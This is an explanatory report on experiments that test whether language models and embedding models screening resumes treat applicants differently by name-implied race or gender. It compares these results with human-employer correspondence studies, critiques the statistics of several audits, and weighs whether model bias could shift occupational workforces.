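# Resume screening by language models: name bias and its effect on who enters occupations

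## How models screen resumes and what a changed name can reveal

Resume screening is the stage of hiring at which a screener, either a person or software, sorts written applications and decides which candidates go on to a phone call or an interview. Since about 2023, employers have been able to give this work to large language models, and researchers have been testing whether those models treat applicants alike when only their names differ. Economists first developed this test to study human employers. A harder question is whether a model's preference for some names changes who works in an occupation, and whether the changed workforce then shapes later models.

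A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. Given a job advertisement, a resume and an instruction, it produces a continuation, which the employer uses as an assessment. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with earlier hiring algorithms. Conventional algorithms learn to imitate people's ratings of past applications, whereas a language model needs only a description of the task. An employer with no hiring records can therefore use one, and a preference in the output may be unrelated to that employer's past choices.

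Developers build these models in two stages. They first train a base model on text, and it learns to continue any passage the way its training text would, including the prejudices. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and meet the developer's standards for a good answer. Gaebler and colleagues consider post-training key to avoiding the overt discrimination of base models, but they add that it may leave traces of bias that are hard to predict. A preference in a finished model could come from the training text, from post-training, or from both, and researchers cannot tell which by testing only the finished model.

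### Four ways to put a resume to a model

In the simplest format, the model scores each applicant. Gaebler and colleagues built a pipeline that did this with real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They gave the model the job requirements, the applicant's resume and a transcript of the applicant's interview answers. They asked it to write a summary, rate the applicant from 1 to 5 on experience, professionalism and fit, and then give an overall recommendation ranging from "definitely do not hire" to "definitely hire". An employer using such scores must also choose a cutoff for advancing applicants, and that choice matters a good deal.

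In the yes-or-no format, the model decides whether a candidate advances. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told each model to act as a hiring manager, showed it one job posting and one candidate profile, and asked for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to offer a phone screen. The posting gave only the firm, job title, location and date, so the model had little information besides the profile. The researchers also set the temperature, which controls randomness in word choice, to zero, which removes most of the variation between answers to repeated requests.

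When a model ranks applicants against each other, a small preference can matter more than it would in a score, because someone has to come first even when two resumes are equally good. As an example of ranking, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, list a 2024 experiment by Glazko and colleagues in which GPT-4 ranked a resume lower when it mentioned disability-related awards.

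Retrieval by embedding works differently from the other three, since the model writes nothing. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, placed so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The system converts the job description to one list, *j*, and each resume to another, *r*, and then measures closeness, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*r*, *j*) = (*r* · *j*) / (|*r*| |*j*|)

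The recruiter receives the resumes whose numbers are closest to those of the job description. A name is part of the resume's text, so it can change the numbers as any other word can. The model produces no verdict or rationale to inspect.

Results from one format do not necessarily carry over to another. Keita and colleagues point out that researchers have usually measured different outputs on different candidates, so two studies may disagree because the models differ or only because the studies measured different things.

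### The experiments on human employers

In a name experiment, which economists call a correspondence experiment, a decision-maker sees applications that differ only in a name suggesting race or gender. In the best-known one, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered help-wanted advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious resumes that were randomly assigned White-sounding or African-American-sounding names. White names drew 50 percent more callbacks. *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts this at about 10 resumes per callback for White names and about 15 for African-American names. The callback rate was 6.5 percent for African-American names and roughly 3.2 percentage points higher for White names. A better resume also helped less if the name on it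 was African-American. The gap was much the same across occupations, industries and employer sizes.

The modern benchmark, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), is far larger, covering 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. The researchers aimed to sample 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and to send each job four pairs of applications. In each pair, one application had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They counted a name as distinctive if more than 90 percent of the people who have it belong to one race. They randomized work histories, schools, ages and other details, and measured whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

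Employers contacted 25.1 percent of the White-named applicants and 23.0 percent of the Black-named ones. After a regression that accounts for sex, age, education, region and the other varied details, the average gap is 2.1 percentage points in favor of White names. This is the study's main estimate, which Keita and colleagues quote.

Gao and colleagues instead give the human gap as 1.6 points, and describe it as what remains within employers once occupation is also held fixed. In the study itself, three other quantities come to 1.6, and none of them comes from holding employer and occupation fixed. The first is the gap for one reference resume, that of a man under 40 who lists no associate degree, club or pronouns, in a regression that lets the effect of race vary with other details. The second is the average gap implied by an alternative statistical model of how the gap varies between firms.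 The third is an estimate of the spread between firms, rather than a gap between races. There would be little reason to adjust for employer and occupation anyway, because each job received applications in Black-White pairs, so the 2.1 figure already compares applicants to the same employers. This makes 2.1 the better benchmark. The choice matters because a model with a two-point gap looks worse than human employers if their gap is taken as 1.6, and about the same if it is taken as 2.1.

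Racial and gender gaps varied widely between firms, which the averages don't show. Kline and colleagues estimated that the fifth of firms with the largest racial gaps accounted for 46 percent of the contacts that applicants with Black names lost. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names and expected only about one of those to be a false positive. The average gender gap was almost exactly zero, yet firms differed more on gender than on race. Apparel stores favored women by about 6 points, while two wholesalers of durable goods favored men by about 3.

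This benchmark is not purely human either. Of the 108 companies, 83 took applications through another firm's hiring platform, and such platforms often advertise automated screening. Racial gaps varied much less between platforms than between companies, so Kline and colleagues doubted that screening algorithms explained the differences. Still, the 2.1-point gap reflects whatever mix of people and software these large employers used.

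### What a name carries besides race and gender

Names differ in more than the trait a researcher wants to test. Keita and colleagues cite evidence that a name also signals education, income and citizenship. Names can suggest age too, because they go in and out of fashion. Kline and colleagues picked first names common among people born between 1974 and 1979, then attached them to applicants aged 22 to 58. Their Black surnames include Pierre, Francois and Muhammad, which might suggest a Haitian family or a Muslim one, and their White surnames include Yoder and Stoltzfus, which many Americans would associate with the Amish. If a reader reacted to any of these signals, the reaction would look like a response to race in the data.

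Names can also signal social class, but this may not be a serious problem in studies of human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class from the names. Kline and colleagues compared contact rates for individual first names within each race and gender group. They reasoned that if class mattered, these rates should differ, because the names are associated with different family backgrounds. They could not reject the hypothesis that all the first names in a group had the same contact rate. This is some evidence against a class effect, but weaker evidence against an effect of anything the names in a group share.

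A changed name can alter a language model's output for reasons unrelated to identity. Models process text in fragments called tokens, and an unusual name can break into more of them than a common one, which Keita and colleagues list as one such reason. Large name pools help, because no single odd name then dominates the result. It also helps to check whether the model associates the names with the intended groups. When Gaebler and colleagues asked models to report the race and gender of their invented applicants, the answers mostly matched the intended group more than 90 percent of the time. Keita and colleagues, whose profiles added pronouns and club memberships to the name, found that four models identified the Black, Hispanic, Asian and Arab profiles almost without fail but the White ones in only 8 percent of cases, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. Such an experiment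 may be closer to comparing Black applicants with applicants of unspecified race than with White applicants.

With these reservations, the result of a name experiment is causal. The researcher assigns the name at random or puts different names on the same resume, so qualifications cannot explain a difference in treatment. But the result applies only to one decision, at one stage, for the sort of resume the researcher wrote. Kline and colleagues note that they could miss bias that appears later in hiring, or among applicants with stronger or weaker qualifications than those in their experiment.

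A name experiment is also limited when the screening system deletes names before the model processes the resume. The experiment will correctly find that names have no effect, but the rest of the text may still reveal the applicant's race or gender. Gaebler and colleagues tested this with their real applicants. Removing names and pronouns barely changed the differences in selection rates between groups, and models could still infer race and gender accurately from the remaining text.

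### Gaps, ratios and the four-fifths rule

Researchers mainly report the size of a name effect as a callback gap or a selection ratio. The callback gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the rates at which two groups are advanced. The selection ratio is one group's rate divided by the other's.

Take 1,000 pairs of resumes, identical except for the name. A screener advances both members of 140 pairs, only the White-named member of 60, and only the Black-named member of 10. It has then advanced 20 percent of the White-named applicants and 15 percent of the Black-named ones. The callback gap is 5 points with White names ahead, and the selection ratio is 15/20, or 0.75. Only the 70 pairs with split decisions carry any information about the gap. McNemar's test, which Gao and colleagues use, compares the two kinds of split:

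χ² = (|60 − 10| − 1)² / (60 + 10) ≈ 34.3

A value above 3.84 would already be unlikely (less than a 5 percent chance) if the name made no difference.

In the United States, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's four-fifths rule flags a selection ratio of 80 percent or lower as a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group. The rule would flag the screener in the example. If the screener had advanced 80 and 75 percent of the two groups instead, the gap would still be 5 points, but the ratio would be 0.94 and the rule would not flag it. A gap in points is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying rates. The human benchmarks also fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The ratio is about 0.67 for Bertrand and Mullainathan's callbacks and about 0.92 for Kline and colleagues' contacts, although the gaps are fairly close, at 3.2 and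 2.1 points.

The same set of scores can favor different racial groups, depending on the cutoff the employer chooses. When Gaebler and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rate the real Texas applicants, the model gave the top score of 5 to Black and Hispanic applicants more often than to White ones. With a cutoff of 4, White applicants passed more often, and with a cutoff of 3, the groups passed at nearly equal rates. The estimates were imprecise, and real applicants differ in their qualifications, so these ratios cannot show that race caused the differences.

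### From one decision to a workforce

The larger worry about name preferences is a feedback loop, in which a model's outputs change the world or the data from which later models learn. The claim has four links:

1. The model's choice depends on the name.
2. That choice changes who is hired.
3. The hires change the workforce share, the percentage of people in the occupation who belong to a given group.
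4. The new share enters the data and text that train later models, and changes what those models prefer.

Changing the name on a resume can show whether the name affects a model's output, but not whether that output affects who gets hired. That second question requires evidence from real hiring, where a recruiter may overrule the model or never look at its output. Kline and colleagues cite research in which unequal callbacks predicted unequal hiring, but they also warn that making the first stage fairer may only postpone discrimination to the next.

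Assessing the third link requires knowing how many people the occupation hires and loses each year, how many employers share the same preference, and whether rejected applicants find the same work elsewhere. The current makeup of a workforce is a poor guide to the effect of biased hiring. Kline and colleagues found that the firms favoring men were in industries with much lower shares of female employees. That pattern would appear if biased hiring had shaped those industries, but it would appear equally if employers were favoring whichever sex they were used to seeing, or if women had learned where not to apply.

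The fourth link depends on whether labor statistics and ordinary writing about an occupation reflect changes in who works in it, how quickly they do so, and whether a model trained on them then chooses differently. Even if all four links hold, the loop would not necessarily worsen an imbalance. A model that favored women in a mostly male occupation would, if anything, reduce it.

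## The first name experiments on language models, 2023 and 2024

The early experiments tested whether a model's choice depends on the name, the first step in the loop. In one of the best known, published in March 2024, Bloomberg journalists Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti asked GPT-3.5, then OpenAI's most widely used model, to rank equally qualified resumes 1,000 times. According to FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024), the model favored some groups so strongly that it would have failed the benchmarks used to assess job discrimination.

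### Bloomberg's ranking test and the argument over chance

The reporters took real job postings from Fortune 500 companies for four roles: financial analyst, software engineer, HR specialist and retail manager. For each role they had GPT-4 write eight nearly identical resumes, which they edited to show the same education, years of experience and last job title. They also compiled 800 names, 100 for each gender within four racial or ethnic groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White). In each trial they randomly assigned one name from each of the eight groups to the eight resumes, shuffled the order and asked the model to rank the candidates. If names made no difference, each group would rank first about 12.5 percent of the time.

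For the analyst job, GPT-3.5 put Asian women first more than twice as often as Black men, according to Bloomberg's account in the Online Journalism Awards' *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*. ZDNET's *4 ways AI is contributing to bias in the workplace* gives the share of first places for Asian names as 32 percent, compared with 25 percent in an even split. For the software job, Black women came first 11 percent of the time, 36 percent less often than the leading group, which is a selection ratio of 0.64 and well under four-fifths. However, no group was at a disadvantage for every job, and men's names seldom came first for the HR and retail jobs. OpenAI told Bloomberg that results from an unmodified model might not reflect how businesses use it, and that businesses could remove names beforehand.

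In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, Lerner objected that the reporters had not tested whether such differences could be due to chance. This is a fair criticism of the method, and the four-fifths rule doesn't answer it. If a sorter picks a winner at random 1,000 times from eight groups, the group picked most often will typically win about 141 times and the group picked least often about 109 times, a ratio of 0.77. A fair sorter would therefore fail the four-fifths rule more often than not if the rule is applied to those two groups.

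Lerner applied a chi-square test to the first-place counts that Bloomberg had published:

χ² = Σ (observed count − 125)² / 125

The larger the sum, the less likely a random sorter would be to produce counts so uneven. The p-value is that probability, and researchers usually call a result significant if it is below 0.05.

| Job | p-value, GPT-3.5 | p-value, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 0.0000 | 0.2034 |
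| Software engineer | 0.4736 | 0.1658 |
| HR specialist | 0.0000 | 0.0617 |
| Retail manager | 0.2229 | 0.6654 |

Lerner concluded that there was "no evidence of racial bias in Bloomberg's data set". The table contradicts this, because GPT-3.5 departed from an even split in two of the four jobs by far more than chance would explain. Gender could account for most of the HR result, since the test combines race and gender and men seldom ranked first. The analyst result is harder to explain by gender. If Asian names ranked first in 320 of 1,000 trials, they were about five standard deviations above the expected 250.

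Bloomberg's and Lerner's figures for the software job are inconsistent. If Black women came first in 110 of 1,000 trials, 36 percent less often than the leading group, then the leading group came first about 172 times. Even if the other six groups came first equally often, the chi-square statistic would be 20.8 and the p-value about 0.004, far below Lerner's 0.47. Either Bloomberg's percentages come from different trials than the published counts, or somebody made a mistake.

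The objection is strongest for GPT-4. None of its four results is significant, and pooling them gives a p-value of about 0.11. Lerner reports two p-values for the software job, 0.1658 and 0.2442, but neither is close to significant. Lerner concedes that a small preference could still exist, because 1,000 trials might be too few to detect it.

Lerner also argues that the model was less biased than human recruiters, since Black names lost 1.5 percentage points in Bloomberg's data and 2.1 in the large experiment by Kline and colleagues. But the base rates differ, and the relative loss was larger with the model. Losing 1.5 points from 12.5 percent lowers an applicant's chance by 12 percent, while losing 2.1 points from 25.1 percent lowers it by about 8 percent.

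Lerner's company stands to gain if employers distrust resume screening by people or by models, because it runs anonymous practice interviews for software engineers and connects the best performers with employers regardless of their resumes. The same article describes a second experiment, in which GPT-4 graded several thousand LinkedIn profiles of people who had used the platform. The grades barely predicted who passed a technical interview. They split the engineers into two groups, with 45 and 50 percent chances of passing. The model also overrated people from top schools. The experiment did not vary names, so it did not test for racial bias, but it does suggest that GPT-4 was a poor judge of these engineers.

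### Smaller differences when the model gives scores

Unlike rankings, scores allow ties, and when researchers asked GPT-3.5 for scores, the average differences between groups were small.

*Computer says 'no'* (Lippens, 2024) describes an experiment run entirely in Dutch in June 2023, before Bloomberg's. It used 1,920 vacancies in 23 occupations from the Flemish public employment service. Each vacancy was paired with a suitable resume in 18 versions that differed only in the name, which suggested one of nine ethnic identities and one of two genders. GPT-3.5 scored each of the 34,560 combinations from 1 to 100 on how likely it would be to invite the candidate to an interview.

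Candidates with Dutch names scored 67.6 on average, and everyone else scored 65.9. The penalty relative to Dutch names ranged from about 1 point for White American names to 2.4 for Eastern European ones. White Americans are not generally a disadvantaged group, so part of the penalty may reflect a mismatch between the name and the language of the application. Comparing the two American groups gives a cleaner measure of racial bias, and White names scored about 0.9 points higher than Black ones. Men and women scored about the same on average, with some differences by occupation.

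An average difference of 1.7 points may still matter for callbacks, because the model gave so many resumes the same scores. It gave exactly 70 in 42 percent of cases and exactly 50 in another 25 percent. With a cutoff of 50, nearly 97 percent of candidates would be invited, leaving little room for a callback gap. With a cutoff of 70, the gap could be much larger. If the 1.7 points came entirely from resumes dropping from 70 to 50, about one resume in twelve would have dropped, putting Dutch names ahead by 8.5 percentage points. Lippens did not measure this, but the hypothetical example shows why a difference in average scores can't stand in for a callback gap.

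Lippens also found larger differences between individual names than between groups. One Central African man's name averaged 7 points less than another, but this probably reveals little about those names. Each of the 812 full names appeared only about 43 times, and the scores had a standard deviation of 13 points, so chance alone would produce gaps of 7 points or more between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 45 or so names in a group. Lippens cautions that there may be too few repetitions to compare some names.

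Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, used fewer names and repeated each one much more often. They chose 32 names, four for each gender within four racial or ethnic groups, from a list that other researchers had tested for the race, class and immigrant status people associate with each name. They took one real resume for each of ten occupations, from mechanical engineer to nursing assistant, and had university careers staff check the resumes. They used three prompts, one for rating the resume, one for the likelihood of an interview and one for the likelihood of hiring. GPT-3.5 scored every combination of name and resume 50 times under each prompt, producing 48,000 scores from 1 to 100.

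Race made a statistically significant difference only under the rating prompt, where White names scored 0.9 points higher than Black names, 1.1 higher than Asian names and 0.8 higher than Hispanic names in the regression. The gender difference was not significant under any prompt, although women's 0.3-point deficit under the interview prompt was close to significant.

Even the gap of about one point probably overstates the average difference between White-named and Black-named resumes. The regression also includes the workforce share of racial groups in each occupation, which appears from the published standard errors to be the share of the applicant's own group. Each extra percentage point of that share lowers the predicted score by 0.014. White workers average 73 percent of the workforce in the ten occupations and Black workers 14 percent, so this term offsets about 0.8 of the 0.9 points,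 which would leave an average difference of only about 0.1 points.

Armstrong and colleagues see a pattern of stereotyping, in which women score lower in mostly male occupations and White names score higher in occupations with more White workers. They base this on charts of average scores and did not test whether the effect of a name changes with the occupation's makeup. Their regression shows lower scores in occupations with more women, but this applies whatever name is on the resume. They used only one resume per occupation, so the scores could differ because some resumes were better than others.

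### What GPT-3.5 wrote when it had only a name

In their second study, Armstrong and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write resumes for people with each of the 32 names applying for a job in the United States. They collected ten resumes per name, 320 in all, and coded the contents by hand. The differences were much easier to see in the resumes than in the scores.

Of the resumes with Hispanic names, 65 percent listed Spanish. Of those with Asian names, 45 percent listed languages, usually Asian ones. Fifteen of the 80 resumes with Asian names described work or education in Asia, and three of the 80 with Hispanic names described both work and education in Mexico. No resume with a Black or White name included foreign experience. One Hispanic woman's resume had a section stating that she held a green card. These differences appeared even though the researchers had picked names that people were unlikely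 to associate with immigrants.

The model followed familiar stereotypes, giving most computing and engineering jobs to men, especially Asian men, and most administrative, business and retail jobs to women. It gave no one with a Black name an engineering job.

Armstrong and colleagues also report that women's resumes had 16 fewer months of work experience than men's, but this figure compares only White women with White men, because their regression lets the gender gap vary by race. In the same regression, Black women had about 5 months less than Black men and Hispanic women about 4 months less than Hispanic men, while Asian women had 2 months more than Asian men. The researchers note in their discussion that White men stand out from everyone else.

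The two studies' results may differ because a name matters less when the model is scoring a finished resume that already includes education and work history. A model given only a name has to write the resume from its associations with that name or its idea of a typical resume. The writing study is good evidence that GPT-3.5 had absorbed stereotypes, but weak evidence about how it would treat an applicant who supplied a full resume.

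### Embedding models and the 85 percent figure

The starkest results of the period came from embedding models, which do not generate text. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested three of these models, all derived from the open model Mistral-7B, on 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. They placed one of 80 first names at the top of each resume, with 20 names each for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. The surname was always Williams, which belongs to about as many Black Americans as White ones.

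For each job description, the researchers selected the 10% of resumes that the model placed closest to it and used a chi-square test to check whether the selected resumes were evenly divided between the groups. They ran 27 tests for each comparison, one for each combination of nine occupations and three models. The table gives the percentage of tests in which each group was selected significantly more often.

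| Names compared | First group ahead | Second group ahead | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black | 85.1 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| Men's and women's | 51.9 | 11.1 | 37.0 |
| White men's and White women's | 18.5 | 25.9 | 55.6 |
| White women's and Black women's | 48.1 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| Black women's and Black men's | 66.7 | 14.8 | 18.5 |
| White men's and Black men's | 100 | 0 | 0 |

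Resumes with Black men's names did worst, and worse than one would predict from the separate results for race and gender. Men's names did better than women's overall, but Black men's names usually did worse than Black women's, and they did worse than White men's in every test.

The 85.1 percent is a share of tests, so it doesn't mean that a Black applicant's chance of selection was 85 percent lower. A model might, for example, select 10,000 resumes from a pool of 50,000 with White names and 50,000 with Black names. If 5,100 of those selected had White names and 4,900 had Black names, the chi-square statistic would be 4.0, just above the 3.84 needed for significance, and the test would count as a preference for White names. But the selection rates would be 10.2 and 9.8 percent, so a Black applicant's chance would be only 4 percent lower. If all 27 tests had come out this way, the share of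 tests favoring White names would have been 100 percent.

The true gaps may have been much larger than in this example, but the share of tests does not measure their size. Wilson and Caliskan (2025) encourage the misreading themselves in *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a summary for general readers. They write that Black men's names, compared with White men's, "were selected 0% of the time". They had found that Black men's names had the higher selection rate in none of the tests.

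The preferences also did not match the makeup of the occupations. The models sometimes favored women's names for engineering jobs, where women hold 15 percent of positions, but not for human resources, where they hold 77 percent. They favored Black names only for teachers and a mixed category of managers, neither of which has an especially large share of Black workers. Wilson and Caliskan infer that the models treat White and male as a general default, rather than reproducing what they learned about each occupation. This is evidence against a simple loop in which models copy the existing workforce, though nine occupations is a small sample.

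The results depended heavily on which names the researchers picked. In the main experiment, the White names appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in a large body of web text, to mirror the sizes of the two populations. When Wilson and Caliskan repeated the tests with White names that were about as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9 percent of tests and White names in 22.2 percent.

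White and Black applicants differ in practice partly in how common their names are, so the first version is closer to what a recruiter using these models might see. The second version is a better test of whether the models respond to race or merely to how familiar a name is. Neither version matches names precisely, because the frequencies count every appearance of a word. For example, the count for May, the most frequent "White woman's name", must include the month. Still, a preference that reverses when the names become rarer is poor evidence of a stable preference for White applicants as such.

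Resume length also affected the results. When Wilson and Caliskan cut each resume down to a name and job title, White names were favored in 62.9 percent of tests and Black names in 33.3 percent. The gaps in selection rates grew, but they favored Black names more often than they had with the full resumes. This fits the idea that a name has more influence when there is less other text, but it doesn't show that the influence consistently favors one group.

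In November 2026, Kong's *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* examined how changing a name affects the components of a retrieval score. Unlike the models above, the system tested, ColBERTv2, turns each word or word fragment into its own list of numbers. It then finds the best match in the document for each fragment of the query and adds up the match scores, so a researcher can see which parts of the query account for a change in the total. Kong made 55,440 name swaps, combining 33 professions, 120 pairs of names and 14 short profiles, with queries such as "Who is an experienced doctor?"

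Small words such as "who", "is" and "an" accounted for more of the change in score, on average, than words about the profession or experience. Kong found that other edits produced the same pattern, so it is not specific to identity bias. In a smaller set of comparisons, swapping names moved the score by 11.4 percent on average, swapping in invented strings of letters moved it by 13.7 percent, and changing numbers moved it by only 1.5 percent.

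The comparison with invented strings does not establish that the name effect is just noise, because an invented string also removes a recognizable name and the comparison used only five pairs per type of edit. Race and gender labels predicted some of the response to names, but so did the letters in the names, and the two overlap. Like the reversal with rarer names, this is a reason to include control edits, such as swaps between names from the same group, before attributing a change in an embedding score to race. Kong tested one model on mostly synthetic profiles, so the results do not directly overturn those for the Mistral-based models.

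### Results that favored women and minority applicants

While some researchers were finding penalties for Black or foreign names, Gaebler and colleagues found the opposite. They took the applications of 801 real candidates for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, one for each gender within four racial groups. They changed the name, pronouns and titles to match, and randomly assigned each version one of three similar Texas universities. They tested eight models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, four Claude models from Anthropic, and two from the French company Mistral.

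The models rated women moderately higher than men. They also generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than White ones, although the racial differences were smaller in the Mistral models. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when Gaebler and colleagues reworded the prompt, removed the request for a written summary, left out the interview transcripts, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the racially diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia.

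Other researchers found a similar gender preference when they had ten models score resumes in three industries and ranked the candidates by score. Most of the models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, with the largest effect in healthcare. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o showed the bias in all three. The researchers also varied how much information the resumes contained. More information should weaken the preference if a model uses gender only to infer missing qualifications. The added information made no difference for eight of the ten models, which suggests that their preference did not come from such inferences.

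Experiments on GPT-3.5 produced conflicting results, so they cannot all be measuring one fixed preference. The model ranked Black names low for Bloomberg's analyst job, gave non-Dutch names slightly lower scores in Flanders, showed almost no average racial gap across ten American occupations, and rated minority teachers above White ones.

The choice of occupation explains some of the conflict. Teaching is a mostly female profession, so a preference for women there need not extend to engineering, and Bloomberg's results changed direction from job to job. The wording of the prompt also matters, since Armstrong and colleagues found a racial difference with only one of three prompts when using the same model, names and resumes. In addition, the three scoring experiments used three successive releases of GPT-3.5, and any of OpenAI's changes between them could have affected how the model treated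 names.

Other early results also conflicted. Gaebler and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Tamkin and colleagues that found disparities similar to those they found, and work by Veldanda and colleagues (2023) and Haim and colleagues (2024) that found disparities in the other direction. Because the early studies never reached a consensus, the preference for women and Black applicants in many newer models is not a reversal of one.

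## Name experiments on newer models, 2025 and 2026

The largest test of newer models against an older one appeared in June 2026. Gao and colleagues had each of 14 models assess 24,024 pairs of invented applicants, four for each of 6,006 real entry-level jobs. The applicants in each pair differed only in name, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name. The firms were sampled to resemble those in the field experiment by Kline and colleagues. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favored White names by 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favored White names, and most favored Black names, by up to 3.01 points.

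GPT-3.5 said yes to the White-named applicant alone in 953 pairs and to the Black-named applicant alone in 443, so the callback gap is:

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percent

McNemar's test gives a statistic of about 186, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the racial gap. But GPT-3.5 passed 91 percent of all applicants, including roughly 92 percent of those with White names and 90 percent of those with Black names, for a selection ratio of about 0.98. The employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment had almost the same gap in percentage points, but they contacted only about a quarter of applicants, so their ratio was 0.92. A screener that passes nine applicants in ten is also of little use to an employer, and the result doesn't show how GPT-3.5 would have chosen if it had been more selective.

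The table shows which group was ahead and by how many points. The gender figures come from 48,048 pairs per model. "ns" marks a gap whose 95 percent confidence interval includes zero.

| Model | Released | Said yes (race test) | Racial gap | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | White, 2.12 | Men, 1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | Black, 0.35 (ns) | Women, 5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 48% | Black, 0.61 | Women, 1.85 |
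| Llama-3.1-8B | 2024 | 42% | Black, 3.01 | Women, 0.84 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2024 | 52% | Black, 0.16 (ns) | Women, 0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 2025 | 40% | Black, 0.37 | Women, 0.03 (ns) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 2025 | 13% | Black, 0.16 (ns) | Women, 0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | Black, 1.04 | Women, 2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | Black, 0.70 | Women, 0.41 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 2025 | 58% | Black, 0.40 | Not reported |
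| Qwen3.5-397B | 2026 | 49% | Black, 1.04 | Women, 0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 78% | Black, 0.14 (ns) | Men, 0.11 (ns) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2026 | 53% | Black, 0.67 | Women, 0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | Black, 1.60 | Women, 0.67 |

Seven of the later models, each from a different developer, favored Black names by a margin that remained statistically significant after correction for 14 tests. The racial gaps for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast were not significant after the correction. GPT-oss-120b approved 13 percent of applicants in the race test but 45 percent in the gender test, and Gao and colleagues don't explain the difference.

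### How much rests on one old model

Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal across generations of models. Half of this claim is well supported, because thirteen models from eight developers showed no sign of human employers' preference for White names, at least when answering yes or no about one applicant at a time.

The evidence that models used to favor White names comes from GPT-3.5 alone. That model rejected unusually few applicants, and its preference was not stable across experiments, since it rated minority applicants above White ones in the Texas teaching experiment. Models released close together can also differ a lot. The two Llama models came out four months apart, but their racial gaps differ by 2.85 points, which is more than the size of GPT-3.5's own gap. Showing a change between generations would require testing several models from 2023.

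Gao and colleagues also report that racial and gender gaps go together across models, and take this as a sign of a common cause. The correlation is about 0.31 for the 13 models with both figures, but about −0.07 without GPT-3.5, so the later models don't show this pattern. Claude 3 Haiku had by far the largest preference for women and no clear racial preference, while Llama-3.1-8B had the largest preference for Black names and a fairly small one for women.

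Gao and colleagues suspect that post-training caused the reversal. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) suspect the same in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, the published version of the Texas experiment. The gaps might be larger in real use, because these job postings contained so little detail. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which gaps of up to 12 points in favor of Black and female applicants appeared when the prompts included realistic context.

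### Opposite gender results from GPT-3.5

Black men and Black women may fare differently, and an average racial gap can hide this. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented resumes from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. They drew work histories, education and skills at random from 25,000 real resumes and added names suggesting a Black or White man or woman. They published an expanded version in 2025.

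Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women 0.22 higher and Black men 0.30 lower. Black applicants scored only 0.07 points below White applicants on average, because Black women's 0.16-point lead over White women partly offset Black men's lower scores. An experiment that reported only this average would have missed both differences.

These differences are small on a 100-point scale, so An and colleagues also estimated each group's chances of advancing if an employer advanced everyone who scored at least 80, about 35 percent of applicants. Compared with White men's chances, Black women's would be 1.7 percentage points higher, White women's 1.4 points higher and Black men's 1.4 points lower. The selection ratio for Black men against White men would be about 0.96.

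The expanded version added GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), a summary by the researchers, all five models scored women higher than men. The summary is less clear about Black men, since it first says that "most" models scored them lower than White men and then that the pattern held in all five. Either way, newer models did not always favor Black applicants over White ones, and Black men could be the exception in some experiments. Gao and colleagues do not report racial gaps separately for men and women, so their results can't show whether Black men were an exception.

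An and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favored women, but Gao and colleagues found that it favored men by 1.92 points. Several differences in study design could explain the conflicting results.

The most likely explanation for the different results is the form of the answer. GPT-3.5 answered yes for 91 percent of applicants in Gao and colleagues' experiment, so the experiment mainly measured which applicants the model placed in the bottom tenth. The cutoff of 80 in the other experiment separates roughly the top third from everyone else. Both results could be correct if a model favors women among strong applicants and men among weak ones. Neither team tested the same resumes in both formats, so this explanation is a guess.

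The experiments also used different jobs. Gao and colleagues looked for job titles containing words such as "analyst" and "coordinator" at very large companies, while An and colleagues started from advertisements on Indeed and Snagajob, a site for hourly work. The experiments may also have used different releases of GPT-3.5.

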